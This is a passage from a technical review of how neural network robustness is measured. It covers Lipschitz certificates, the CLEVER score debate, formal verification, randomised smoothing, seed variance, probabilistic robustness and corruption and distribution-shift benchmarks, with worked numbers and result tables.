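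Computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard, as Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) note in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. The simplest upper bound is the product of the constants of the separate layers. If each of ten layers stretches distances at most threefold, this bound is 59,049. The product is valid but usually far too large, because it assumes that every layer's output points in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. On a randomly generated 30-layer network, Xu and Sivaranjani obtained a product of about 30 billion, while the slope at the centre of their test region was 0.0015.

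Their own method computes a bound for a small region around one input. Many neurons respond with a nearly constant slope there, so the method has to allow for fewer possibilities. As the region shrank, the proved bound on the 30-layer network fell close to 0.0015. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, the mean certificate was 6.14 times larger than with the product of the layers. A local bound holds only inside its region, so the certificate cannot be larger than the region.

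Designers can also build a network so that its constant is known in advance. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network has a constant of at most 1, and computing the certificate takes only one ordinary run of the network on an image. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve every length, to keep the bound tight. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters, from at most 32 million in most earlier systems. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they report certified accuracy up to 8 points above previous networks of this type at an L2 radius of 1. They had to leave out attention, the mechanism by which many modern networks relate distant parts of an input, because it has no straightforward Lipschitz bound. AlphaFold and ESMFold rely on attention, so the method can't be applied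 to them directly.

### CLEVER and the difference between a bound and an estimate

In 2018, proofs of this kind were practical only for small networks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed the CLEVER score, which estimates the Lipschitz constant from a sample instead of proving a limit on it. CLEVER is now mainly of historical interest, but the argument over it still applies to any robustness score based on sampling.

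For a predicted class $c$ and a rival $j$, the score uses the gap $g(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$. The steepest slope of $g$ near the image is its largest gradient norm in a ball around that image. Weng and colleagues drew 1,024 random points in a ball of radius 5, computed the gradient at each and kept the largest norm. They repeated this 500 times.

The largest of all these values is probably still below the true maximum. To correct for this, they used extreme-value theory, which describes how the maxima of large samples behave. They fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a definite upper end, and took the fitted end point $\hat{a}$ as the steepest slope:

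$$\text{CLEVER} = \min\left(\frac{g(x)}{\hat{a}},\; 5\right).$$

A gap of 6 and a fitted end point of 12 give a score of 0.5. Repeating the calculation for every rival class and taking the smallest score covers all misclassifications.

The scores looked reasonable on average but were too high for some images. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the average L2 score for randomly chosen rival classes was 0.30, below the average distance of 0.65 that a strong attack needed. On Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, 15% to 25% of images, depending on the rival class, had a score larger than the distance at which the attack succeeded. Those scores cannot be lower limits, because an adversarial example lay closer. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess was small and that the rate on the other two networks was at most 4%. But these are minimum error rates, because a better attack might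 have exposed more errors.

The sampling may be part of the problem. An image for these networks has about 150,000 values. In a ball with that many dimensions, almost all the volume lies near the surface, so points drawn uniformly from the ball are about 5 units from the image, but the scores concern distances below 1. Sampling could easily miss a steep slope close to the image.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructed a case in which the estimate fails completely. In this case, a fragile network's gradients are masked by first rounding each input value up to one of 255 levels. The rounding leaves the network almost as fragile as before but makes its output a step function, with zero gradient at practically every random point. CLEVER therefore treats the network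 as constant and gives it the highest possible score.

The theory behind CLEVER doesn't cover functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which the theory does cover. He observed that any finite sample will miss ramps that are narrow enough. A computer's limited precision can have a similar effect. CLEVER's output doesn't show when this happens, so a tester can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate failed.

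*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the inventors' reply, argues that the score is for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can compute gradients as if the rounding step left the image unchanged. The score is also computed before the final conversion to probabilities, where gradients often vanish. Computed this way on a 121-layer ImageNet network, the average score for random rival classes was 0.36 without rounding and 0.26 with it, so rounding no longer made the network look falsely robust.

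This deals with the staircase if the tester knows about it. Goodfellow had already granted that a tester who finds the cause of the masking may be able to remove it. The reply does not make the estimate a lower bound, and the errors on Inception-v3, an ordinary network, occurred without a staircase.

### Formal verification

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an image and a radius, and determines whether any input within that radius of the image receives a different label. It returns an example if one exists and otherwise proves that there is none.

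Most verifiers work on networks whose neurons are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Once the verifier has fixed which neurons are on and which are off, the network is linear and easy to check. But 500 neurons have about $10^{150}$ combinations of on and off, so the verifier has to rule out most of them without checking them individually. It does this by computing a range of possible values for each neuron. Suppose a neuron subtracts a pixel value between 0.1 and 0.3 from one between 0.4 and 0.6. The result lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the neuron is always on and the verifier can rule out every combination in which it is off. When the range includes zero, the verifier may have to examine both cases separately.

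These ranges are safe but often too wide, because simple interval arithmetic does not account for two quantities depending on the same pixel. If a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, subtracting it from itself must give 0, but the intervals give anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so fast verifiers that rely on the ranges alone often have to return "unknown". A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem until it reaches an answer, which may take too long to be practical.

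To find the robustness radius, a tester runs the verifier at different distances. If the verifier finds an adversarial example within 0.08, the tester tries 0.04. If the verifier proves that there is none within 0.04, the tester tries 0.06. Each result halves the interval that contains the radius, and the search stops when the interval is narrow enough. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) speeds up this search by reusing results from earlier runs. A combination of neuron states that is impossible in a large ball is also impossible in any smaller ball around the same image, so the verifier doesn't need to check it again.

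The test used a small network and 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is one of the easiest datasets in the field. The standard procedure found the radius to within 0.001 before the time limit for 160 images, and the faster one did so for 185. More than four-fifths of the images remained unsolved.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network by building a new classifier from it. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel value, runs the original network on many noisy copies of the image and returns the most frequent label. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ the probability that the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy. If $p$ is above one half, the smoothed classifier keeps its label for every L2 change smaller than

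$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, this is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. With $p = 0.99$ it is 1.16.

The formula comes from asking how quickly an attacker could reduce $p$. Moving the image by a distance $d$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $d$. The winning label suffers most if it covers everything on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards the other side. In that case its probability falls to

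$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

which reaches one half when $d = R$. The worst case is thus a linear classifier whose boundary lies exactly $R$ away. Any other network with the same $p$ does at least as well.

Testers do not know $p$ exactly, so they estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. The sample size therefore limits the certified radius $R$, however robust the model is. If all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, testers can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/100{,}000}$, or 0.99993, which corresponds to 3.81 standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $R$ can then be at most about 1.9. A million copies with the same label would raise this maximum only to 2.2. More noise also raises it, but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

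Some systems therefore use a diffusion model, a network trained to recover images from noise, to remove the noise before classifying. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Retraining the classifier to handle these images raised certified accuracy on three datasets.

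Running the network so many times per image also limits how many images researchers test. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certified 250 ImageNet images. Each certificate may hold with high confidence, but a certified accuracy near 50% on 250 images has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Massena and colleagues found that their Lipschitz certificates were about 600 times faster to compute than smoothing certificates for a network that labels every pixel of a street scene.

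The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, which may still have an adversarial example very close to the image. Someone who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the original network to save time therefore has no guarantee. The probability $p$ measures how the original network behaves under noise, but it gives a worst-case guarantee only for the smoothed classifier, which takes the vote.

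### Proved accuracy beside attack-tested accuracy

A network can be robust without being easy to certify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) show how large the gap between robustness and certified robustness can be. They trained a "teacher" network on adversarial examples, then trained a "student" of the same design to imitate the teacher on attacked images while also reducing an interval-based upper bound on the student's worst-case loss. They tested both networks with AutoAttack and a complete verifier, and measured changes to the images in the L-infinity norm throughout.

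| Dataset and radius | Student, no attack | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified | Teacher, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 98.97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 41.99% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 33.16% |

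The third and fourth columns bound the true share of test images that are safe. For the student on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that share lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, so less than 1% of the images are undecided. Finding this range requires both a proof, which gives the lower bound, and an attack, which gives the upper bound.

The teacher resists AutoAttack better in four of the five rows, but Melis and colleagues put its certified accuracy at about zero. The verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten failures are limited evidence for "about zero", since they would not be surprising even if a quarter of the images were provable. But they do show that low certified accuracy can reflect a difficult proof as much as a weak network.

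Networks that can be certified are still much less accurate. At a radius of 8/255, the student misclassifies 46% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The highest certified accuracy in the study's comparison at that radius is 40.39%, from a specialised network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The RobustBench leader classifies 75.28% correctly under AutoAttack. The 35-point gap roughly reflects the accuracy lost by requiring a proof with present methods. It does not measure how far AutoAttack overestimates robustness, because the two figures come from different networks.

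### The same method with another random seed

Training a network involves random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of the training images. A number called the seed fixes these choices. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks that differed only in their seeds on MNIST, and ten more on images of the Martian surface with or without frost. They stopped training at a fixed accuracy, 99.4% for MNIST and 84% for Mars, to make the networks comparable. They then ran a leading verifier for up to five minutes on each of 100 test images, at several L-infinity radii.

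The MNIST networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a radius of 0.007, the average share of certified images was 54.3%, but its standard deviation between seeds was 28.9 points. On the Mars pictures, the standard deviation was 4.9 to 6.3 points at five radii and 11.8 points at the sixth.

Le and Cao compared this spread with the largest gains claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness, including the 8-point gain in *LipNeXt*. The gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 11.8 points and researchers train each once, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 16.7 points, so a lead of 8 points would be weak evidence that one method is better. Averaging over ten seeds per method would reduce the standard deviation of the difference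 to 5.3 points.

The warning about single runs is sound, but the numbers probably overstate the problem for those eleven papers. Le and Cao trained their networks without anything to encourage certification, whereas the papers propose methods designed to produce it. MNIST studies of certified training also normally use radii of 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.007, the ordinary networks were close to losing their certificates, so a small difference between networks changed whether many images were certified. For Mars, the study's significance test used the largest of six standard deviations. This was significantly above a gain of 8.5 points (p = 0.046) but not above 9.85, and the other five were below both.

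Melis and colleagues allow a rough comparison by reporting two results for their own method in each CIFAR-10 setting, which differ by 0.12 and 0.24 points. Two results per setting are too few to establish the spread between seeds, but they suggest that it is far smaller for networks trained to be certifiable. A single run is still not enough to rank the methods, because the published gains are also small. At 8/255, the student is 0.32 points ahead of the next-best network of its type.

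Choosing the best seed is risky. When Le and Cao split their 100 images into halves, the networks that did well on one half of the MNIST images also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. For Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, though part of that drop may be chance, since each half had only 50 images. Le and Cao consider selection by seed unsound in any case, which is right for comparing methods. But someone who needs one working network may reasonably train ten and keep the best, as long as they measure its certified accuracy on fresh images. A valid certificate for a particular network and image does not depend on the results from other seeds.

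### Changes outside the proof

A certificate covers only its stated perturbation set. A 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, describes the guarantee as holding "within a specified norm ball", and converting it to another norm can weaken it greatly. An L2 certificate of 0.64 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.64 divided by the square root of 3,072, or about 2.9/255. Guaranteeing 8/255 through this conversion requires an L2 certificate of 1.74, close to the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at $\sigma = 0.5$.

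Everyday changes can lie much further from the original image. Moving a sharp vertical edge between black and white sideways by one pixel can switch a column of 32 pixels from 0 to 1 in all three colours. Hardly anyone would notice this change, but its L2 distance is 9.8. Verifiers can handle some other sets of changes if the tester can describe them with linear constraints, such as brightening every pixel by the same amount, up to some limit. Fog, a new camera or an unfamiliar breed of dog can't be described this way.

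The proof also applies to a mathematical model of the network, which a computer only approximates because it rounds every number. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed to expose these rounding errors, on which 3% of verification tools' verdicts were wrong.

The perturbation sets used for proteins are finite, so a tester could in principle prove robustness by trying every allowed mutant. A chain of 100 residues has about 190 trillion variants with exactly five replacements. A BLOSUM limit removes many of them, but each remaining variant would need its own structure prediction.

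## Sampling random noise: how often a small change matters

Attacks and proofs both concern the worst allowed change. A tester can instead add random noise to an input many times and count how often the network still answers correctly. For a classifier $h$ and an input $x$ with correct label $y$, this estimates the probabilistic robustness

$$PR(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\left[h(x+\delta) = y\right],$$

where $\delta$ is noise from a distribution that the tester has chosen. The share of draws with the right label is called the Monte Carlo estimate. It requires nothing from the network except its answers, so it also works on networks that are too large for a verifier.

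### How many draws a claim needs

If noise causes an error with probability $p$, then $n$ independent draws contain no errors with probability $(1-p)^n$. This equals 5% when $p \approx 3/n$, so if $n$ draws produce no errors, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 at this confidence level takes 30,000 draws with no errors, or about 47,000 with one error.

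Measuring a failure rate takes more draws than showing that it is low. To estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10%, a tester needs around 100 failures, which takes about a million draws. All these numbers are for a single image.

### Multilevel splitting

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates much rarer failures with multilevel splitting, a method from 1951 that breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. The score for each noisy copy of the image is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. The network fails when this difference reaches zero.

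The procedure starts with 10,000 noisy copies and keeps the 10% with the highest differences. The lowest difference among them becomes the first level, which a random copy reaches with probability 0.1. The program then duplicates the kept copies at random until there are 10,000 again. To spread the duplicates out, it moves each one 1,000 times by a small random amount and cancels any move that would take it below the level or outside the allowed noise. The top 10% of the new set define the second level, and the process repeats until the level reaches zero. If the copies pass six levels and 30% of the last set fail, the estimated failure rate is $0.1^6 \times 0.3$, or 3 in 10 million.

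Each level takes about 10 million runs of the network, so estimating a failure rate of one in a billion takes about 90 million. Plain sampling would need around 100 billion runs to estimate that rate to within 10%.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A verifier had already established that the network could violate 172 of 500 stated properties. Splitting found a violation of each one, typically in about 3 seconds. Plain sampling took about 3 minutes for 10 billion draws and found no violation for eight of them. By the $3/n$ rule, finding no violation in 10 billion draws shows only that the violation rate is below 3 in 10 billion.

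When no failure exists, the levels never reach zero, so the program stops once its estimate falls below a chosen minimum and reports a rate of zero. A reported zero does not prove that no failure exists, because the copies spread out from those closest to failing and may never reach a small, isolated region of errors. Too few random moves can also bias the estimate, and images with more pixels need more moves.

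*PROVEN* (2018) avoids sampling by adapting the bounds that worst-case verifiers compute. It proves that a specified type of noise leaves the label unchanged with at least a chosen probability. Accepting even a small risk of a changed label gives a much larger certified radius than accepting none.

### Long noise and a nearby boundary

Noise can move an image much further than its robustness radius and still hardly ever change the label. For example, suppose a linear classifier has an L2 robustness radius of 1 at an image of 28 by 28 pixels. If independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 is added to each of the 784 pixels, the average squared length of the noise is 784 × 0.25² = 49. The noise therefore has a length of about 7, which is seven times the distance to the boundary.

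Only movement towards the boundary can change the label, and that is one direction out of 784. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.25, the same as in any other. Reaching the boundary takes $1/0.25 = 4$ standard deviations, which happens with probability

$$\Phi(-4) \approx 0.00003,$$

or about 3 times in 100,000. Nearly all of the noise's length moves the image parallel to the boundary. The image thus has a probabilistic robustness of 99.997% even though an attacker needs a change only a seventh as long as the noise. A test with 30,000 draws would find no failure 39% of the time.

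The result depends on the pixels varying independently. Brightening every pixel by 0.25 also moves the image a distance of 7, but if the classifier gives all pixels equal weight, this change moves it either straight toward the boundary or straight away from it. When the change is toward the boundary, the label changes every time.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that a linear classifier with $d$ inputs withstands random noise about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest harmful change. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this to networks whose boundaries curve only gently. They also showed that an attacker who can combine only $m$ randomly chosen directions needs a change about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as the smallest harmful change. With 1% of the directions, the attacker needs a change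 about ten times as large, but it may still be too small to notice in a large picture.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used the linear formula in reverse. For each test image, they measured the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used it to predict the distance to the nearest error. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the prediction was close to the distance at which a PGD attack found an error.

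The prediction can still be far off for a single image. For one photograph of a panda, noise produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which implies an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack targeting one class found an error at 0.189, but an attack that allowed any wrong class found one at 0.024. A low failure rate under noise therefore doesn't guarantee a minimum distance to an adversarial example.

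### θ-robustness and robustness curves

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, apply sampling to a network's average error over a whole dataset. For $n$ inputs $x_i$ with correct values $y_i$, the mean squared error under noise $\epsilon$ is

$$\mathrm{MSE}_\epsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(y_i - \mathrm{NN}(x_i+\epsilon)\right)^2.$$

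A network is θ-robust if θ is the smallest error level that satisfies

$$\Pr[\mathrm{MSE}_\epsilon \le \theta] \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. A lower θ means a more robust network. Levene and Harris set $\alpha$ to 0.05 and approximate θ by Monte Carlo sampling. The program adds noise to the dataset, computes the error and repeats this many times. With 1,000 repetitions, θ would be the 950th smallest error.

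The tests scale the noise to each input feature, so $\sigma = 0.1$ means a tenth of that feature's standard deviation. They round whole-number features after adding the noise and leave categories such as sex unchanged. They raise $\sigma$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For datasets with several numerical features, they also vary the probability that each value is changed, from 25% to 100%.

For classification, the Brier score replaces the squared error. It is half the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true values (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others). With two classes, a network that gives the correct one a probability of 80% scores $(0.2^2 + 0.2^2)/2 = 0.04$. A completely confident wrong answer scores 1.

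A robustness curve plots θ, divided by the error without noise, against $\sigma$. Levene and Harris fit each curve with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used to describe growth:

$$f(\sigma) = d + (a-d)\exp\left(-e^{-b(\sigma-c)}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the floor, $a$ the ceiling, $b$ the growth rate and $c$ the noise level at which the curve is steepest. When every pixel receives noise, the curve for MNIST has a ceiling of 31.3 and is steepest at $\sigma = 0.40$. The error has doubled by $\sigma = 0.15$.

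Every fitted curve is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 so that datasets can be compared. A dataset's robustness index is the share of the noise range where its curve lies below another dataset's, averaged over the other four datasets.

| Dataset | Error without noise | Noise level at which θ is twice that error | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer death rates, 31 years | 10.19 (squared error) | 0.055 | 0.99 |
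| Flu vaccination rates, 31 countries | 12.82 (squared error) | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis, 569 records | 0.0203 (Brier) | 0.303 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis, 237 records | 0.1059 (Brier) | above 1 | 0.28 |
| MNIST, 1,000 test images | 0.0137 (Brier) | 0.153 | 0.17 |

The index ranks cancer deaths as the most robust, although their error doubles soonest. This happens because the index rescales the curves, which removes the difference in size that a user would care about most. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the fitted error for cancer deaths is 26 times its starting value, while for heart disease it is 1.5 times. After rescaling, the cancer error is only 11% of the way to its ceiling of 242, while the heart disease error is 37% of the way from its floor to its ceiling.

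The ceiling for cancer deaths is also an extrapolation, because the curve is steepest at $\sigma = 0.97$ and the tests stop at $\sigma = 1$. All the fits have an $R^2$ above 0.99, but this is little evidence that they are accurate for small noise. The fitted curve for cancer deaths starts at 1.25 times the error without noise, when by definition it should start at 1 times that error.

A more basic problem is that θ mixes ordinary error with instability. Suppose one network is always wrong by 3 and never changes its answer, while another is exactly right without noise but moves by 3 when noise is added. Both have θ = 9. Levene and Harris define a second quantity that separates them by comparing the network with its own first answer:

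$$\mathrm{MSE}\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\mathrm{NN}(x_i) - \mathrm{NN}(x_i+\epsilon)\right)^2.$$

It is 0 for the first network and 9 for the second. None of their tables reports it.

Dividing θ by the error without noise does not solve the problem, because it makes accurate networks look fragile. A network that gave all ten digits equal probability would have a Brier score of 0.45, which is 33 times the MNIST network's error without noise. For heart disease, a network that always answered 50–50 would score 0.25, only 2.4 times the heart disease network's error without noise. The ceilings of the fitted curves, 31.3 and 2.2, are close to these ratios, so they seem to show mainly how accurate each network was before noise was added.

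θ also says little about individual inputs. In a large dataset the random variations average out, so the error is nearly the same in every repetition and the 95% level lies close to the mean. A few images that fail often would barely change it. The quantile that Robey and colleagues compute separately for each image is better at revealing them.

### Which training helps against noise

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 networks trained on seven image datasets. They conclude that adversarial training also improves robustness to random noise, usually by more than methods designed for that purpose. They tentatively suggest that there may be little practical need for the specialised methods.

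That conclusion depends on which images they count. Their noise scores leave out every image that the network misclassifies without noise, and adversarial training increases the number of such images. Multiplying each noise score by the accuracy without noise gives how often, over all test images and noise draws, the network is right both with and without the noise. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, with noise drawn uniformly from an L-infinity ball.

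| Training | Accuracy without noise | Score for noise up to 8/255 | Right before and after noise up to 8/255 | Right before and after noise up to 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 44.6% | 0% |
| On images with uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 66.4% | 0% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.9% | 98.7% | 88.7% | 61.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 46.3% |

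For noise up to 8/255, the adversarially trained network has the best noise score but is the least accurate. It becomes the most accurate only when the noise is much stronger. Someone who expects faint sensor noise and no attacker would do better with ordinary training, or with training on noisy images, which takes no longer than ordinary training (3 seconds per pass through the data, against 30 for PGD).

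Zhang and colleagues defend their count by rightly arguing that a "robustly wrong" network isn't robust in any useful sense. But Robey and colleagues also count images that stay wrong as failures, because they compare each answer with the true label. On their own CIFAR-10 networks, Robey and colleagues found that 88.6% of images kept the right label under at least 99% of random changes with their method, compared with 82.3% with PGD training.

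The benchmark also draws only 100 noisy copies per image. That is enough to estimate the average failure rate over 10,000 images, but not to pin down the rate for any one image. An image with no failures in 100 draws could still have a failure rate of 3%. An image with a true failure rate of 2% would pass the benchmark's 99% threshold about 40% of the time.

### When nobody knows the noise

Testers usually choose Gaussian or uniform noise because it is convenient, but a real camera may produce a different kind. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the lowest probabilistic robustness over a whole set of noise distributions. The result lies between worst-case robustness and the value for any single distribution in the set. If the set includes every distribution, the result equals worst-case robustness, because one of them always produces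 the adversarial example.

Their estimator learns a distribution of harmful noise for a fixed classifier. A small network sets the parameters of a mixture of Gaussians. The estimator draws coarse noise patterns from this mixture, enlarges them to the size of the image, and limits each pixel's change to the allowed radius. Training adjusts the mixture to shrink the classifier's margin. The estimator then measures how often the learned noise causes errors on test images.

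At a radius of 16/255, a CIFAR-10 network kept the right label for 97.2% of draws with uniform noise and 95.3% with Gaussian noise, but only 76.3% with the learned noise. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0%. These figures exclude images the network misclassified before any perturbation.

Wang and colleagues call the estimate conservative, but it isn't a guaranteed lower limit because, like an attack, it can miss the worst case. Noise that adapts to both the image and its label should do at least as much harm as noise that adapts only to the label, which is a special case of it. In their tests, however, robustness was 76.3% with noise that used both and 64.9% with noise that used only the label, so the first search missed the minimum by at least 11 points. The estimate is still a useful warning that uniform noise can be too easy a test.

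### Accidents and attackers

Supporters of probabilistic robustness argue that some risk is acceptable in most systems. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in front of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train one that never fails, so a manufacturer needs to know how often it fails, which a single adversarial example doesn't show. Zhao likewise considers the likelihood of failure the more practical measure.

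Tolerating rare failures can also preserve accuracy. For a simple problem with two classes and linear classifiers, Robey and colleagues proved that the accuracy lost by requiring robustness to all but a fixed share of changes shrinks towards zero as the number of input dimensions grows. If the classifier must be robust to every change, the loss does not disappear. As in the 784-pixel example, this is because few random changes move the image far towards a given boundary. If the changes fill a ball evenly in 784 dimensions, 99% of them move it by less than a twelfth of the ball's radius, so a classifier that is allowed to fail on the other 1% needs a much smaller margin.

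The objection is that an attacker will look for the changes that this classifier ignores. Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 93.8% of images correctly under random noise, but only 0.7% under a PGD attack. Webb and colleagues accept that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the network can keep trying random changes. If 3 in 100,000 changes cause a failure, 100,000 attempts have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

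Accidental noise also has many chances to cause an error. If a camera took 30 pictures a second and each had that failure rate, independent noise would cause an error about every 18 minutes. Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious an error would be and whether the system can correct it from the next picture. The calculation also assumes that the test noise matches the camera's and that every picture is as far from a boundary as the test picture.

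## Testing classifiers on altered and newly collected inputs

Classifiers in use receive images degraded by blur, fog and compression as well as noise, and the images may come from cameras, hospitals or places absent from the training data. Researchers call this difference between training inputs and inputs in use a distribution shift. To test its effects, they either alter existing test images with a program or collect new ones.

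### Corruption benchmarks

The best-known set of altered images is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's test photographs. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists them as noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), blur (defocus, glass, motion, zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog) and digital changes (brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity, so the full test gives 75 error rates per model.

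Hendrycks and Dietterich combined these by comparing each model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images that a model misclassifies under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error averages this ratio over the 15 corruptions. A value below 1 means fewer errors than AlexNet. An invented example with two corruptions shows why dividing by AlexNet's error matters.

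| Model | Error under noise | Error under brightness change | Mean error | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 40% | 60% | 1 |
| Network A | 48% | 32% | 40% | (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.70 |
| Network B | 64% | 20% | 42% | (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65 |

Network A makes fewer mistakes, but network B has the better corruption error, which divides a network's error under each corruption by a baseline's. The baseline makes half as many errors under brightness changes as under noise, so each point of error under brightness changes counts twice as much. Dividing by the baseline stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the score. But network A is still the better choice for someone who meets both corruptions equally often. If one is more common, the choice depends on how often each occurs in use (the operational profile).

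A second version of the measure first subtracts each model's error on clean images. Suppose the baseline misclassifies 30% of clean images and network B 10%. Noise then adds 50 points to the baseline's error and 54 to network B's, so network B's relative corruption error for noise is 54/50 = 1.08. Network B loses more accuracy than the baseline, although it still classifies more of the noisy images correctly.

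Measuring only how much performance drops can make a weak model look robust. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) show this in *ControlledShifts*, which tests networks that predict where road users will move. In one test, the error in the predicted end point grew by 12% for a crude baseline that ignored the map and all other traffic, and by 21% for Wayformer, a much better network. The baseline therefore got the higher stability score, 0.954 against 0.917, even though its end points were off by 12.8 metres and Wayformer's by 2.9. For this reason, Navarro and colleagues report quality and stability separately.

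Averaging over severities can also hide a reversal in how two models rank. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that one model's advantage over another may disappear when the same kind of shift becomes only slightly stronger.

### Newly collected images

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a new test set that followed ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the old test set. The new images had no added fog or noise, so even a careful attempt to collect the same kind of data produced a noticeable shift.

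Other variants differ from ImageNet by design. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses ImageNet-Sketch (sketches), ImageNet-R (other non-photographic renditions), and ImageNet-A (unaltered photographs that standard models tend to misclassify). Because the makers of ImageNet-A selected its photographs for their difficulty, a low score on it shows that such photographs exist but not how common they are.

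WILDS, a collection of datasets released in 2021, tests classifiers on changes in data that arise in actual applications, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, wildlife photographs from new camera locations and satellite images from later years. A network with standard training classified tissue slides correctly about 93% of the time when they came from hospitals in its training data and about 70% of the time when they came from a new hospital.

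### Effective robustness

A model may do well on new images simply because it is a better classifier. Across many models, accuracy on the old test set often predicts accuracy on the new one along a nearly straight line. Effective robustness is the distance above that line:

$$\mathrm{ER}(f) = A_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\left(A_{\text{old}}(f)\right).$$

Here $A$ is accuracy and $\beta$ is the line, which researchers fit to a group of other models.

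Li and colleagues report values of the measure for CIFAR-10, where the new inputs are a mixture of corrupted images and images from four other collections with the same ten classes.

| Network | Ordinary images | Shifted images | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD attacks | 83.4% | 64.6% | 65.7% | −1.1 |
| Trained on attacks limited by visual similarity | 71.6% | 57.1% | 54.8% | +2.3 |
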